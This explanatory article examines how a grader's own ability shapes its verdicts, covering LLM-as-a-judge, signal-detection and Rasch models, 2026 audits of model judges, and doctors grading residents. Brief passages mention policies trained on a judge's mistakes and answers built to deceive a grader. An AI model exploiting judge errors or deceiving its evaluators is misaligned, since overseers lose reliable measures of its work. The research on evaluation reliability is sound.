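# How a grader's own competence affects its verdicts on other people's and other models' answers

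## What it means for a grader's ability to enter the grade

Grading means comparing a piece of work with a standard and giving a verdict, such as a mark, a pass or fail, or a preference for one answer over another. The grader may be an examiner, a referee for a scientific journal, or a language model that marks another model's answers. The grader's own ability at the task can affect the verdict. Psychologists and specialists in educational testing have long studied how, and the question now matters to AI developers too, because they use language models to mark work that those models may be unable to do themselves.

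In September 1990, Marilyn vos Savant, a columnist for the American magazine *Parade*, answered a reader's puzzle about a game show. A car stands behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant a switch to the remaining one. Vos Savant advised switching. Robert Sachs, a professor of mathematics at George Mason University, judged her answer wrong. "You blew it!" he wrote, explaining that once one door is ruled out, each of the other two has a 1/2 probability of hiding the car. According to John Tierney, in *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (1991), vos Savant estimated that she had received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing with her, and close to 1,000 of the critics signed with a Ph.D.

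Vos Savant was right. The first door hides the car one time in three, and the host's move does not change that, since he can always find a goat to show. So the other closed door wins two times in three. This holds only if the host must always reveal a goat and offer the switch. The published wording did not state that condition, but vos Savant said her critics had never raised that objection. Sachs later admitted his mistake.

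Sachs rejected a correct answer to a question he would have got wrong himself, and there are several possible explanations. He may have marked anything in a popular magazine harshly, been unable to tell a good argument about probability from a bad one, or compared the answer with his own and rejected it because the two differed. His letter is evidence for the last explanation, since it gives his own solution as the reason for the verdict, but one letter isn't enough to be sure.

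### Language models as graders

Developers used to have two main ways to evaluate machine-written text, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Experts could read it, which was thorough but slow and expensive, or a program could count the words it shared with a reference text, which was fast but missed much of the meaning. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) presented the first systematic study of a third option, which it called "LLM-as-a-judge", where a large language model (LLM) grades the answers. The judge can score a single answer, choose the better of two, or compare an answer with a solution that the developer supplies. It costs little and can explain its verdicts. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the practice had spread into the social sciences,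 along with doubts about the validity and reliability of the verdicts.

*FairJudge* (2026) names two uses for judges, evaluation and training. In evaluation, their verdicts add up to a score or a ranking of models. In training by reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces answers, each answer earns a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded kind more likely. If a judge sets the reward, its mistakes become part of what the policy learns, as a later section discusses.

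How much skill the judge needs for either job depends on whether it has a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes the verdict as *v* = LLM(*q*, *r*, *c*), where *q* is the question, *r* the reference answer and *c* the candidate answer. Here the judge mostly has to decide whether *c* and *r* are equivalent. Some developers give the judge even less to do. In *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), a program compares mathematical answers with the reference, and the judge is used only when the reference is a verbal description that a program can't match answers against.

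Grading is reference-free when the judge is not given the reference *r*, so *v* = LLM(*q*, *c*). In one such prompt from *VerifyBench* (2025), the judge receives a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, and must analyse both and finish with yes or no. The judge has to supply for itself whatever the reference would have provided.

Many graders work without a reference answer because none is available. One of Zheng and colleagues' test questions asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and no answer key could list every good one. Other questions have a single right answer, but nobody has paid an expert to write it down, or nobody knows it yet. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a reference answer particularly for factual tasks where the judge may lack reliable knowledge, but on the hardest of those tasks the developer may lack that knowledge too.

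### Threshold and discrimination

Suppose that every answer is either correct or wrong and that the grader either accepts or rejects it. The grader is right when it accepts a correct answer or rejects a wrong one. Accepting a wrong answer is a false accept (many papers call it a false positive), and rejecting a correct answer is a false reject (a false negative). The false-accept rate is the share of *wrong* answers that the grader accepts, and the false-reject rate is the share of *correct* answers that it rejects.

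These two rates reflect two properties of the grader, its discrimination and its threshold. Signal-detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, separates them. In this theory, each answer makes an impression on the grader, somewhere on a scale from bad to good. Correct answers make a better impression on average than incorrect ones, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups' average impressions, measured in units of their spread. The grader accepts every answer above its threshold, which is high for a severe grader and low for a lenient one.

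*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to the question of when language models act, gives the standard formulas. Let *H* be the share of correct answers accepted and *F* the share of wrong answers accepted. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. Discrimination is *d′*, and zero means that the grader cannot tell the groups apart. The threshold is *c*, and a positive value means severity. Here are four invented graders, each of whom marks 100 correct and 100 wrong answers:

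| Grader | Correct accepted | Correct rejected | Wrong accepted | Wrong rejected | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sharp, neutral | 84 | 16 | 16 | 84 | 2.0 | 0 |
| B: sharp, severe | 60 | 40 | 4 | 96 | 2.0 | +0.75 |
| C: sharp, lenient | 96 | 4 | 40 | 60 | 2.0 | −0.75 |
| D: blunt, neutral | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 0.5 | 0 |

B and D both reject 40 correct answers. B rejects them because its threshold is high, and lowering it would turn B into A. D would not become A at any threshold. A and D each accept 100 answers. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines leniency as the total a judge awards minus the total the work deserves. Both score zero by that measure, although A makes 32 mistakes and D makes 80.

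The average mark can also mislead about a grader's severity. If grader A marks 1,000 answers of which only 100 are correct, it accepts 84 of the correct ones and 144 of the wrong ones, for a pass rate of about 23% when the true rate is 10%. If 900 of the 1,000 are correct, it accepts 772, for a pass rate of 77% when the true rate is 90%. With the same threshold, the grader looks lenient towards a weak policy and severe towards a strong one. Judging a grader's severity therefore requires knowing which answers were correct.

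The formulas also assume that the impressions of correct and wrong answers are equally spread out, which may be false. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a remedy, which is to ask the grader for degrees of confidence as well as a yes or no. Each level of confidence then acts as a separate threshold, and the resulting pairs of *H* and *F* trace a curve. The area under the curve measures discrimination without assuming equal spread.

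### Three ways in

Competence could move the threshold. A skilled grader may notice more faults and mark more harshly, or may know how difficult the task is and mark more gently. One could test this by comparing graders with different solve rates, the share of the questions they answer correctly themselves. If competence affects only severity, *H* and *F* rise or fall together as the solve rate changes, and *d′* stays the same. The statistical models of raters in the next section estimate severity as a separate number for each grader.

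A grader's ability could also limit its discrimination, because correct and wrong answers look more alike to a grader who does not understand the question. On questions the grader cannot solve, *H* and *F* then move closer together, and both false accepts and false rejects increase. In the worst case, *d′* drops to zero and the verdicts are guesses.

The remaining possibility is own-answer matching: the grader works out an answer, rightly or wrongly, and accepts whatever agrees with it. Some judges do part of this by design. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes one, the Arena-Hard judge, whose prompt tells the model to write its own reference answer before it looks at the two responses. When that answer is right, this is a sensible way to mark. When it is wrong, the judge has made itself a false answer key. (Own-answer matching differs from self-preference, which is a judge's bias towards text that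 it wrote itself. A matching answer can come from anyone.)

A pure matcher with a solve rate of 70%, grading questions that each have one correct answer, makes no mistakes on the questions it can solve. On the other 30%, it rejects every correct answer and accepts any wrong answer that matches its own. Its discrimination on those questions is therefore below zero, whereas a grader that simply couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would have a discrimination of zero. This doesn't show in the overall figures. If wrong answers are spread evenly across the questions, and half of those to the unsolved questions are the same as the matcher's own, it rejects 30% of all correct answers and accepts 15% of all wrong ones. That gives a *d′* of about 1.6 and a *c* of about 0.3, as an ordinary, slightly strict grader might have. Yet the matcher would give a score of 100% to a policy that always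 answered as it does, and 70% to a policy that got everything right.

To test whether a grader judges answers by matching them against its own, the experimenter needs a separate record of the grader's own answer as well as the correct one. The experimenter then shows the grader a correct answer, a wrong answer that agrees with its own, and a wrong answer that does not. A grader that simply can't tell right answers from wrong ones should treat the two wrong answers alike, while a grader that is matching accepts the one that agrees with its own and rejects the other.

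This comparison can mislead, because a grader's own mistake is often the one most people find tempting, as 1/2 was for Sachs and thousands of others. A grader might accept a tempting answer without having worked out its own. A better design uses two graders who get the same question wrong in different ways and has each mark both errors. If each accepts its own error and rejects the other's, the reason cannot be that one error is more tempting to everyone.

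### Checking and solving

Two of these possibilities, limited discrimination and own-answer matching, rest largely on the idea that marking an answer takes the same ability as producing it. David Dunning and colleagues argued this about people in *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence* (2003). They described poor performers as "doubly cursed" because lacking the skill to produce correct answers also leaves them without the expertise to notice that their answers are wrong. A related and better-known claim, that the least skilled overestimate themselves the most, is disputed. A mathematics professor argued in Fortune (2023) that the usual calculation behind it may be incorrect. But that dispute is about how people rate themselves, which is a different task from marking someone else's answer.

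The same disagreement exists about language models. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) hypothesizes that a model will tend to fail as a judge on queries where it could not improve its own answer. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite, that accurate evaluation needs much less capacity than generation, because a writer has to plan a long text while an evaluator only has to spot inconsistencies and errors.

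The second view is plainly right for some tasks. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by trying each prime takes two dozen divisions, while checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. With primes of 1,000 digits, as John D. Cook points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), the check still takes a split second, but finding the factors is practically impossible. A grader who could never factor such a number could still mark the answer without error. A grader can also check the answer to the game-show puzzle without probability theory, by playing the game. Tierney played it with the show's former host, Monty Hall, and won four cars in ten rounds without switching and eight in ten rounds with switching.

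Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare phones they could never build. If so, people, alone or with AI assistance, can supply training signals for systems about as capable as themselves. Leike also listed exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than verifying one. Checking code for a hidden flaw without running it may be harder than writing the code afresh. An answer built to deceive the grader may be much harder to evaluate than an honest one.

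Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* places tasks on a scale by how hard they are to check compared with doing them. A sudoku is far easier to check than to solve, adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. A task can also become easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and good test cases do much the same for a program.

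One objection to the general argument is that its examples are a biased sample. People remember factoring and sudoku because the check is easy. Checking can also be harder than producing. Writing a computer program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop. A grader doesn't need to handle every possible program if it can send back whatever it can't follow and ask for a clearer version or a proof. But if it has to give a verdict on the answer in front of it, rejecting whatever it can't follow amounts to setting a high threshold, which leads it to reject the correct answers that are hardest to understand.

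How much a grader's own ability affects the grade depends largely on whether the answer can be checked without solving the problem. A grader can check the factors of a number by multiplying them. A final answer to a hard mathematics problem, given without any working, often can't be checked so directly, and a grader without a reference answer may have to solve the problem and compare.

Experiments are needed to find out whether judges reward what they could have produced themselves. They can test whether a judge rejects correct answers more often when those answers are beyond its own ability, and whether it accepts wrong answers more often when it would have given the same ones. The first effect could come from caution, poor discrimination or matching, while the second points to matching once general temptation is ruled out. These effects matter most when there is a capability gap in the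 policy's favour, meaning that the policy is better at the task than its judge, because more of the policy's correct answers are then beyond the judge's ability. On a task like factoring, neither effect should appear, however large the gap.

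## How psychometrics separates the grader from the work graded

A mark on an exam script depends partly on the script and partly on who marked it. Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other mental traits, has statistical models that try to separate the two. Researchers built them for human raters, such as examiners marking essays or judges scoring dives, and in 2026 several groups applied them to language models. The statistical models account well for a grader's severity, but less well for errors that depend on which grader marks which answer, such as own-answer matching.

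### The many-facet Rasch model

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model of test results in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. John Michael Linacre extended it in 1989 to marks that raters award. Each thing that systematically affects the mark is a facet, and the usual three are the examinee, the task and the rater. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990), in *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring*, give the basic form:

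log(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *B* − *D* − *C* − *F*ₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that the work gets mark *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ is the probability that it gets the mark just below, so the left side is the log-odds of mark *k* over mark *k* − 1. *B* is the ability of the examinee or, when graders mark single answers, the quality of the answer. *D* is the difficulty of the task, and *C* is the severity of the rater. *F*ₖ is the threshold for mark *k*, or how hard it is to get from *k* − 1 to *k* regardless of the rater. *B*, *D*, *C* and *F*ₖ are all in logits. One logit is a difference of 1 in the natural logarithm of the odds.

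A pass-or-fail verdict has only one step, so *F* drops out. Suppose a piece of work is 0.5 logits above the difficulty of the task. With a rater of severity 0, the log-odds of a pass are 0.5, which means odds of about 1.65 to 1 and a probability of 0.62. With a rater of severity 1, the log-odds are −0.5 and the probability is 0.38. On a scale from 0 to 3, the same calculation applies at each step, with *F* included. If the thresholds were −1, 0 and 1, the work would average 1.9 marks from the lenient rater and 1.1 from the severe one.

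A rater's severity lowers the log-odds of a pass by the same amount for all work, but its effect on the probability varies. One extra logit of severity cuts the pass rate from 50% to 27% for borderline work, but only from 98% to 95% for work 4 logits above the difficulty. *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, from Winsteps' help pages for Linacre's software, explains that the Rasch model can add and subtract these terms because it assumes that the rater, the task and the examinee operate independently.

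### Estimating severity

A rater who gives low marks may be severe or may have had weak scripts. Distinguishing the two requires different raters to mark some of the same scripts. When two raters mark the same script, the model gives their log-odds of passing it as *B* − *D* − *C*₁ and *B* − *D* − *C*₂, where *B* is the quality of the script, *D* is the difficulty of the task, and *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the raters' severities. Subtracting the second from the first cancels *B* and *D* and leaves *C*₂ − *C*₁. If two raters mark the same 100 equally good scripts, and one passes 62 while the other passes 38, their severities differ by about 1 logit, however good the scripts were.

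Raters don't all have to mark the same work. If Ann and Ben mark some of the same work, and Ben and Carla also have some in common, the model can compare Ann with Carla. The comparison fails if each rater marks a different question, because a low average could then come from a harsh rater or a hard question.

Linacre and colleagues tried the model on a certification exam for technicians who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen raters marked 287 candidates on 15 items. The items came in three groups of five. For each candidate, a different rater marked each group, and the board rotated the raters so that the combinations kept changing. Severity ranged from 0.51 logits for the harshest rater to −0.35 for the most lenient, even though all the raters had been thoroughly trained. For the same piece of work, the odds of getting the top mark rather than the next one down were about 2.4 times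 as high with the most lenient rater as with the harshest.

Adjusting for rater severity made little difference for most candidates. Rankings by raw score and by adjusted measure correlated at 0.976. But the model estimated almost the same ability for a candidate who scored 25 out of 45 with severe raters (0.43 logits) and one who scored 33 with lenient raters (0.41 logits). With a pass mark of 30, only the second would have passed on raw score. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), an introduction for language examiners, calls this problem the luck of the draw.

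These severities are relative. The microscope exam's analysis set the average rater at zero, so it could not have detected a panel that was too harsh as a whole. The model also estimates the quality of answers from the marks, so it would miss an error that all the raters shared. If a panel of Sachs and other critics had marked vos Savant's correct answer to the game-show puzzle, the model would have shown close agreement among the raters and rated the answer as poor. Correcting such errors requires an outside standard, such as answers already known to be right.

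### Halo and other patterns in the residuals

The model uses its estimates to predict the mark for every combination of work, task and rater. The residual is the actual mark minus the predicted one. If the model describes a rater well, that rater's residuals look random. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, explain how to look for five effects: severity, central tendency (bunching marks in the middle of the scale), randomness, halo, and severity that changes with circumstances.

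Halo occurs when a rater is supposed to mark an essay separately for, say, content, organization and language, but lets one general impression decide all three marks. Eckes and Jin (2022), in *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment*, list several possible causes. The rater may have formed an early impression of the writer, been swayed by one striking feature such as neat handwriting, or failed to keep the meanings of the criteria apart. The last of these could stem from a lack of competence, since a rater who can't tell good organization from good language has little besides the overall impression to base the marks on.

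The usual statistic for a rater is the mean square, which compares the size of the residuals with the size the model predicts and should be close to 1. Halo, in which a rater repeats the same mark across criteria, can push it either way. When the criteria are about equally difficult, the rater's marks vary less than the model predicts, and the mean square falls below 1. It rises above 1 when one criterion is much harder than the others, because the model predicts a lower mark there and the rater doesn't give one. Myford and Wolfe warned in the second part of their paper that interpreting these figures is "not straightforward, but rather context bound".

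Another method is to correlate the residuals, which are the differences between the marks a rater gave and the marks the model predicted. If essays that get a better mark for content than predicted also tend to get a better mark for language than predicted from the same rater, that suggests halo. It doesn't prove it, because people who organize an essay well often write well too. Psychometricians call that overlap true halo and the rater's contribution illusory halo. One way to separate them is to have a different rater mark each criterion and see whether the correlation shrinks, but this is expensive. Eckes and Jin instead used a model that sorts raters into those with illusory halo and those without. In one of two data sets from a German-language exam, the model classified three of 12 raters as possibly showing illusory halo, but it fitted the marks no better than the ordinary model.

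### Generalizability theory

The Rasch model estimates a severity for each rater. Generalizability theory splits the total variation in the marks among its sources and predicts how much more dependable the marks would be with more raters or more repetitions. The data are easiest to analyse when every rater has marked everything several times, which is rarely possible with people but inexpensive with language models.

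Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges from four providers each mark 977 Brazilian student essays three times. The essays were practice pieces for the ENEM, the national secondary-school exam, which gives up to 1,000 points. The whole study, including a second set of essays in English, took 110,571 calls to the models and cost about $460. Sunkavalli pre-registered it, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data. The variation in the Brazilian marks broke down as follows:

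| Source | Share of variation | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 56.7% | The judges as a group rate some essays higher than others |
| Judge | 16.7% | Some judges mark lower than others throughout |
| Judge × essay | 14.3% | A particular judge is harsh or generous to a particular essay |
| Repetition | 7.8% | The same judge gives the same essay a different mark next time |
| Topic | 3.5% | Essays on some topics get higher marks |
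| Judge × topic | 1.0% | A particular judge is harsher on a particular topic |

Without the repetitions, nobody could have separated the judge × essay row from chance, since one unexpected mark might be either.

Adding judges improves a ranking of essays on the same topic more than repeating one judge's marks does, according to an illustrative calculation from Sunkavalli's variance components. With one mark from one judge, differences between the essays account for about 72% of the variance, excluding the judge's overall severity, which affects all the essays equally. Averaging three marks from the same judge raises this to 77%, and no number of repetitions would raise it above 80%, because the judge's reaction to each particular essay recurs every time. Averaging one mark from each of three judges gives 88%. More judges help only if they are wrong about different essays. An error that all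 12 share would be counted in the essay row as a difference in quality.

### What a severity correction leaves behind

A constant severity is easy to deal with. Once the model has estimated it, one subtracts it. The judge × essay row is an interaction, which means that the bias depends on the pairing of a judge with an essay, and no single number per judge can remove it. In the Rasch formula it would be a further term, *I*, with a different value for each pairing:

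log-odds of a pass = *B* − *D* − *C* − *I*

Suppose a grader is neutral towards correct answers it could have produced and 2 logits too severe towards correct answers it could not. If it sees equal numbers of each, the model will estimate its severity at about 1 logit. Among answers 0.5 logits above the difficulty, the grader passes 62% of those within its ability and 18% of those beyond it. Correcting for a severity of 1 logit rates the answers within its ability 1 logit too high and those beyond it 1 logit too low, so the gap between them is still 2 logits. A policy that improved by getting harder questions right would still lose marks for those answers.

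Sunkavalli tested how much correcting the judges' marks helps. Their uncorrected marks for the Brazilian essays typically differed from the human marks by 191 points (the root-mean-square error). Estimating each judge's average offset from 100 human-marked essays and subtracting it reduced the error to 160 points, and fitting a straight line reduced it to 154. Some of the remaining error is in the human marks, which came from essay-correction websites. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite, the harshest of the cheap judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the correction. Afterwards, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

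The judges' severity also varied with the quality of the work. On two of four sets of English essays, they were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones, relative to human raters. A third set showed no such pattern and the fourth showed the reverse, so the effect depends on the task. Where judges are harsher on strong essays, correcting every score by the same amount will undervalue the best work.

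*A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) points out that the basic model also cannot represent a grader who can't tell good work from bad, and proposes a separate index for that ability. In the basic model, better students have a better chance of passing, however severe the rater. In signal detection terms, each rater has their own threshold, but all raters have the same discrimination. Blunt grader D from the previous section would show up only as a rater with unusually large residuals.

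Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, relax both assumptions. They give each rater a separate discrimination parameter and add a bias term for each pairing of a rater with a person. The size of these terms measures how consistent a rater's severity is from one person to the next. But the model restricts discrimination to positive values, whereas a pure matcher's discrimination is negative on the questions it can't solve. The bias terms could absorb this behaviour, but explaining it would take information about what the pairings have in common.

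### Differential rater functioning

Psychometricians look for differential rater functioning, which Wind (2023), in *A sequential approach to detecting differential rater functioning*, defines as severity that is systematically related to irrelevant characteristics of the students after controlling for their achievement. The classic worry is that an examiner is harsher on women than on equally good men, or on one ethnic group than on equally good candidates from another. According to Winsteps' *Rater misbehavior*, Linacre's software automatically corrects for a rater's overall severity, but a user who suspects an interaction between rater and group has to request a separate report.

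The irrelevant characteristic can also be a non-demographic one, such as the examinee's proficiency, which *Detecting differential rater severity in a high-stakes EFL classroom writing assessment* (Khamboonruang, 2023) lists among the possible sources of differential severity. Eckes studied the same German exam that Eckes and Jin used and found no gender bias in the raters as a group, but the raters were less consistent across criteria and speaking tasks than across examinees.

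Whether a grader could have solved the question is another candidate. It has no bearing on whether the answer is right, so it should not affect the verdict. What makes it unusual is that it describes a pairing. An essay's author is a woman whoever marks the essay, but the same question can be within one grader's ability and beyond another's. The statistics can cope with this. *Hierarchical Generalized Linear Models for the Analysis of Judge Ratings* shows that the many-facet model is a special case of a larger family of regression models, in which severity can depend on other measured variables, or covariates. Here is one way to use that freedom, as an illustration and not a published model:

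log-odds of acceptance = *B* − *D* − (*c* + *βS*) − *γU* + *δM*

*S* is the grader's solve rate. *U* is 1 if the grader gets the question wrong when answering it itself and 0 otherwise. *M* is 1 if the answer under review agrees with the grader's own and 0 otherwise. A positive *β* would mean that more capable graders are harsher on all questions, an effect one can subtract. A positive *γ* would mean that graders are harsher on questions they can't solve, and a positive *δ* that they favour answers like their own. To let ability affect discrimination as well, one would multiply *B* − *D* by a slope that depends on *U*.

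Only the questions the grader gets wrong can reveal *δ*, since a matcher makes no mistakes on the others. *B* also has to come from known correct answers, because a mistake shared by the whole panel would otherwise count as good work and hide the matching.

### The 2026 audits of language models

Four studies from 2026 applied these or similar methods to language models. None measured how well the judges could do the task themselves, so none could estimate *β*, *γ* or *δ*. They do show how large severity and interactions are, and two include rough stand-ins for ability.

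Sunkavalli's judges differed widely in severity. On the ENEM's 1,000-point scale, they ranged from 30 points above the human marks (Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6). Two trained people marked each of the English essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages on the same essays spanned 15 to 33% of it. The judges' severities varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's, even after allowing for the wider spread expected from eleven judges than from two people.

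Developers often check a judge by correlating its marks with human marks. This doesn't measure how harshly the judge marks, because a correlation doesn't change when a judge takes 100 points off every essay. On the ENEM essays, all 12 judges had similar correlations, between 0.47 and 0.56.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found something similar for right-or-wrong verdicts. They combined ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort into 60 judge designs. Each design graded 600 answers by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions on many subjects. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3%. Leniency, which they define as the share of a judge's errors that are false accepts, varied far more. It averaged 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one,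 and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 percentage points. On 124 questions where nearly all the designs agreed, three models' errors were all false rejects, while Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all false accepts. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Flash may have favoured answers from another Google model, a possibility discussed in a later section.

The direction of a judge's errors matters even when they are few. A judge that is right 96.5% of the time makes 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts. If all 21 are false accepts, the policy's score comes out 3.5 percentage points too high, and if all are false rejects, it comes out 3.5 points too low. Two equally accurate judges could therefore give the same policy scores 7 points apart.

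In the accuracy figures, a mistake that nearly every judge made would have counted as correct, because the researchers took the majority verdict as the truth for the 553 answers on which at least 90% of the designs agreed. They settled only the other 47 by hand.

A judge's severity can also change when a new model version replaces the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same company, and severity differed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite marked 125 points higher than Nova Lite. A class marked first by Sonnet 4.5 and then by Sonnet 4.6 would seem to have got much worse at writing. Correcting for severity therefore requires a new estimate for each version. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays with each new version would usually have detected four of the five changes. Detecting the smallest,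 19 points, would have taken about 100 essays.

The evidence on halo was less clear. Sunkavalli's planned analysis suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as trained people, but it compared judges marking the Brazilian essays with people marking the English ones. When judges and people marked the same English essays on the same criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Asking for each criterion's score in a separate call roughly halved the halo in the cheaper judges.

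Researchers found interactions wherever they looked for them. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models answer ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment dehumanizes its target or calls for violence. The comments came from a collection in which 11,143 people had answered the same questions. The researchers kept the human estimates of how hateful each comment was and how difficult each question was, and placed the models on that scale. In this study, severity means reluctance to call something hateful, and all nine models were less severe than the median person.

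But a single severity for each model did not describe its behaviour well. In 30 of the 90 model-question pairs, the ratings differed significantly from what the model's overall severity predicted. The models were more likely than expected to apply the general label "hate speech" and mostly less likely to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. Their severity also depended on whom the comment attacked. All nine had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people.

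In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) asked whether model judges and people find the same cases hard. Seventeen small open-weight models rated 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and eight people had already rated the same summaries on these criteria. The researchers fitted a separate Rasch model to each group and used the average size of the residuals to measure how hard each rating was. The groups agreed moderately about which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37) but hardly at all about which ratings were hard (0.15). The models had most trouble with consistency, which requires checking the summary's claims against the article, while people had most trouble with coherence. Residuals mix interaction with chance, so this is weaker evidence than repeated marks would give, but the difference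 between the criteria was too large and regular to be just noise.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared the severity of 33 models with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a measure of general capability, and found a correlation of 0.52. More capable models tended to be less likely to call a comment hateful. Better judgement could explain this, but the researchers point out that changes in how companies train newer models could too. When they reversed the order of the ten questions, only the four least capable of the nine models shifted significantly, which suggests that weaker models are also less consistent. But a general index doesn't show how well a model understands hate speech.

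Cong and colleagues used size as a rough guide to competence and repeated the analysis with only the seven largest judges, which have at least 7 billion parameters. Agreement with people about quality rose slightly, but agreement about which ratings were hard stayed close to zero. Sunkavalli never asked the judges to write an essay. Price might serve as a crude substitute for a measure of their writing ability, but the cheap Nova Lite and the expensive Claude Opus 4.6 were almost equally harsh, at 148 and 147 points below the human marks.

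Vaugrante and Hagendorff had the best setup for testing the effect of ability, because their questions had known answers and were hard enough for judges to fail. They could have had each judge answer all 600 questions first, then compared its verdicts on the ones it got right and the ones it got wrong. But they gave every judge the reference answer, so it only had to compare two answers. That may be why lower reasoning effort made no difference to accuracy, and it makes the judges' high accuracy weak evidence of how they would do without a reference.

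## Do more skilled people grade differently?

The audits of language models in the previous section did not measure the graders' own ability at the task. In some studies of people, researchers tested the graders or looked up the marks they had earned as students, then compared the results with how they graded others. More skilled graders tend to be harsher and more accurate. Whether people undervalue answers they could not have produced is less certain, and seems to depend on the kind of work.

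### Doctors who took the test themselves

In American teaching hospitals, senior doctors watch residents (doctors in specialist training) with patients and grade them. Different examiners often give very different marks. *What drives faculty ratings of residents' clinical skills?* (Kogan et al., 2010, *Academic Medicine*) examined whether the examiners' own skills were part of the reason. Forty-four internal-medicine faculty each saw eight standardized patients, people trained to present the same case the same way every time, and the researchers scored how well the doctors did. The same doctors rated four videotaped residents on the mini-CEX, a form that covers seven competencies on a scale from 1 to 9.

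Doctors who were better at taking a patient's history gave residents lower marks for interviewing (r = −0.55) and organization (−0.35). Doctors with higher process scores, which reflect how they conducted the visit, also gave lower marks for interviewing (−0.41), physical examination (−0.42) and organization (−0.36). The doctors' years of experience made no difference.

A correlation of −0.55 means that history-taking skill accounts for about 30% of the variation in the interviewing marks. With only 44 doctors, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.30 to −0.73. This correlation is the strongest and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The weaker ones are less certain, because with seven competencies and more than one measure of skill, a value around 0.35 could occur by chance. In a conference version with 43 of the doctors, Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2010) predicted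 that more skilled faculty would be harsher, and found a correlation of −0.49 after allowing for teaching experience.

Other studies do find differences by seniority. *The Utility of the Mini-Clinical Evaluation Exercise (Mini-CEX) in the Emergency Department*, a review, cites one study in which junior faculty gave higher marks than senior faculty on every competency, and another in which residents marked medical students more generously than faculty did. The review suggests that less skilled assessors are more lenient. But seniority is a crude measure of skill, and when Kogan and colleagues measured both, they found that only skill mattered.

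The simplest explanation is that more skilled doctors expect more, so their threshold is higher. But they might also discriminate better, seeing faults that others miss. The recordings could in principle separate these explanations, because the researchers had scripted each resident's performance as unsatisfactory, satisfactory or superior. A correlation between skill and marks doesn't show whether skilled examiners marked every performance lower, which would mean they were more severe, or only the poor ones, which would mean they discriminated better.

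Harsher marks from experts also don't show that experts reward only what they could have done themselves. Graders who did that would become harsher as their own ability fell, because more good work would be beyond them, but Kogan and colleagues found that less skilled doctors graded more generously. Graders who compare work with what they would have done could still produce this result if the residents made many mistakes that the weaker examiners also make, since those examiners wouldn't mark those mistakes down. To check this, we would need to know whether the same examiners also undervalued the superior performances.

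### Own practice as the yardstick

Kogan, Conforti and colleagues (2011), in *Opening the black box of clinical skills assessment via observation*, interviewed the same 44 doctors about the reasoning behind their marks after each of the four videos and two live encounters. Many compared the resident with themselves. One objected to the way a resident had announced bad news: "I would never do that." Another noticed that a resident hadn't asked whether the patient had anything else on their mind, and then hesitated: "Am I doing this? Would I expect this of myself?" The doctor wondered whether, if not, it was fair to expect it of someone junior.

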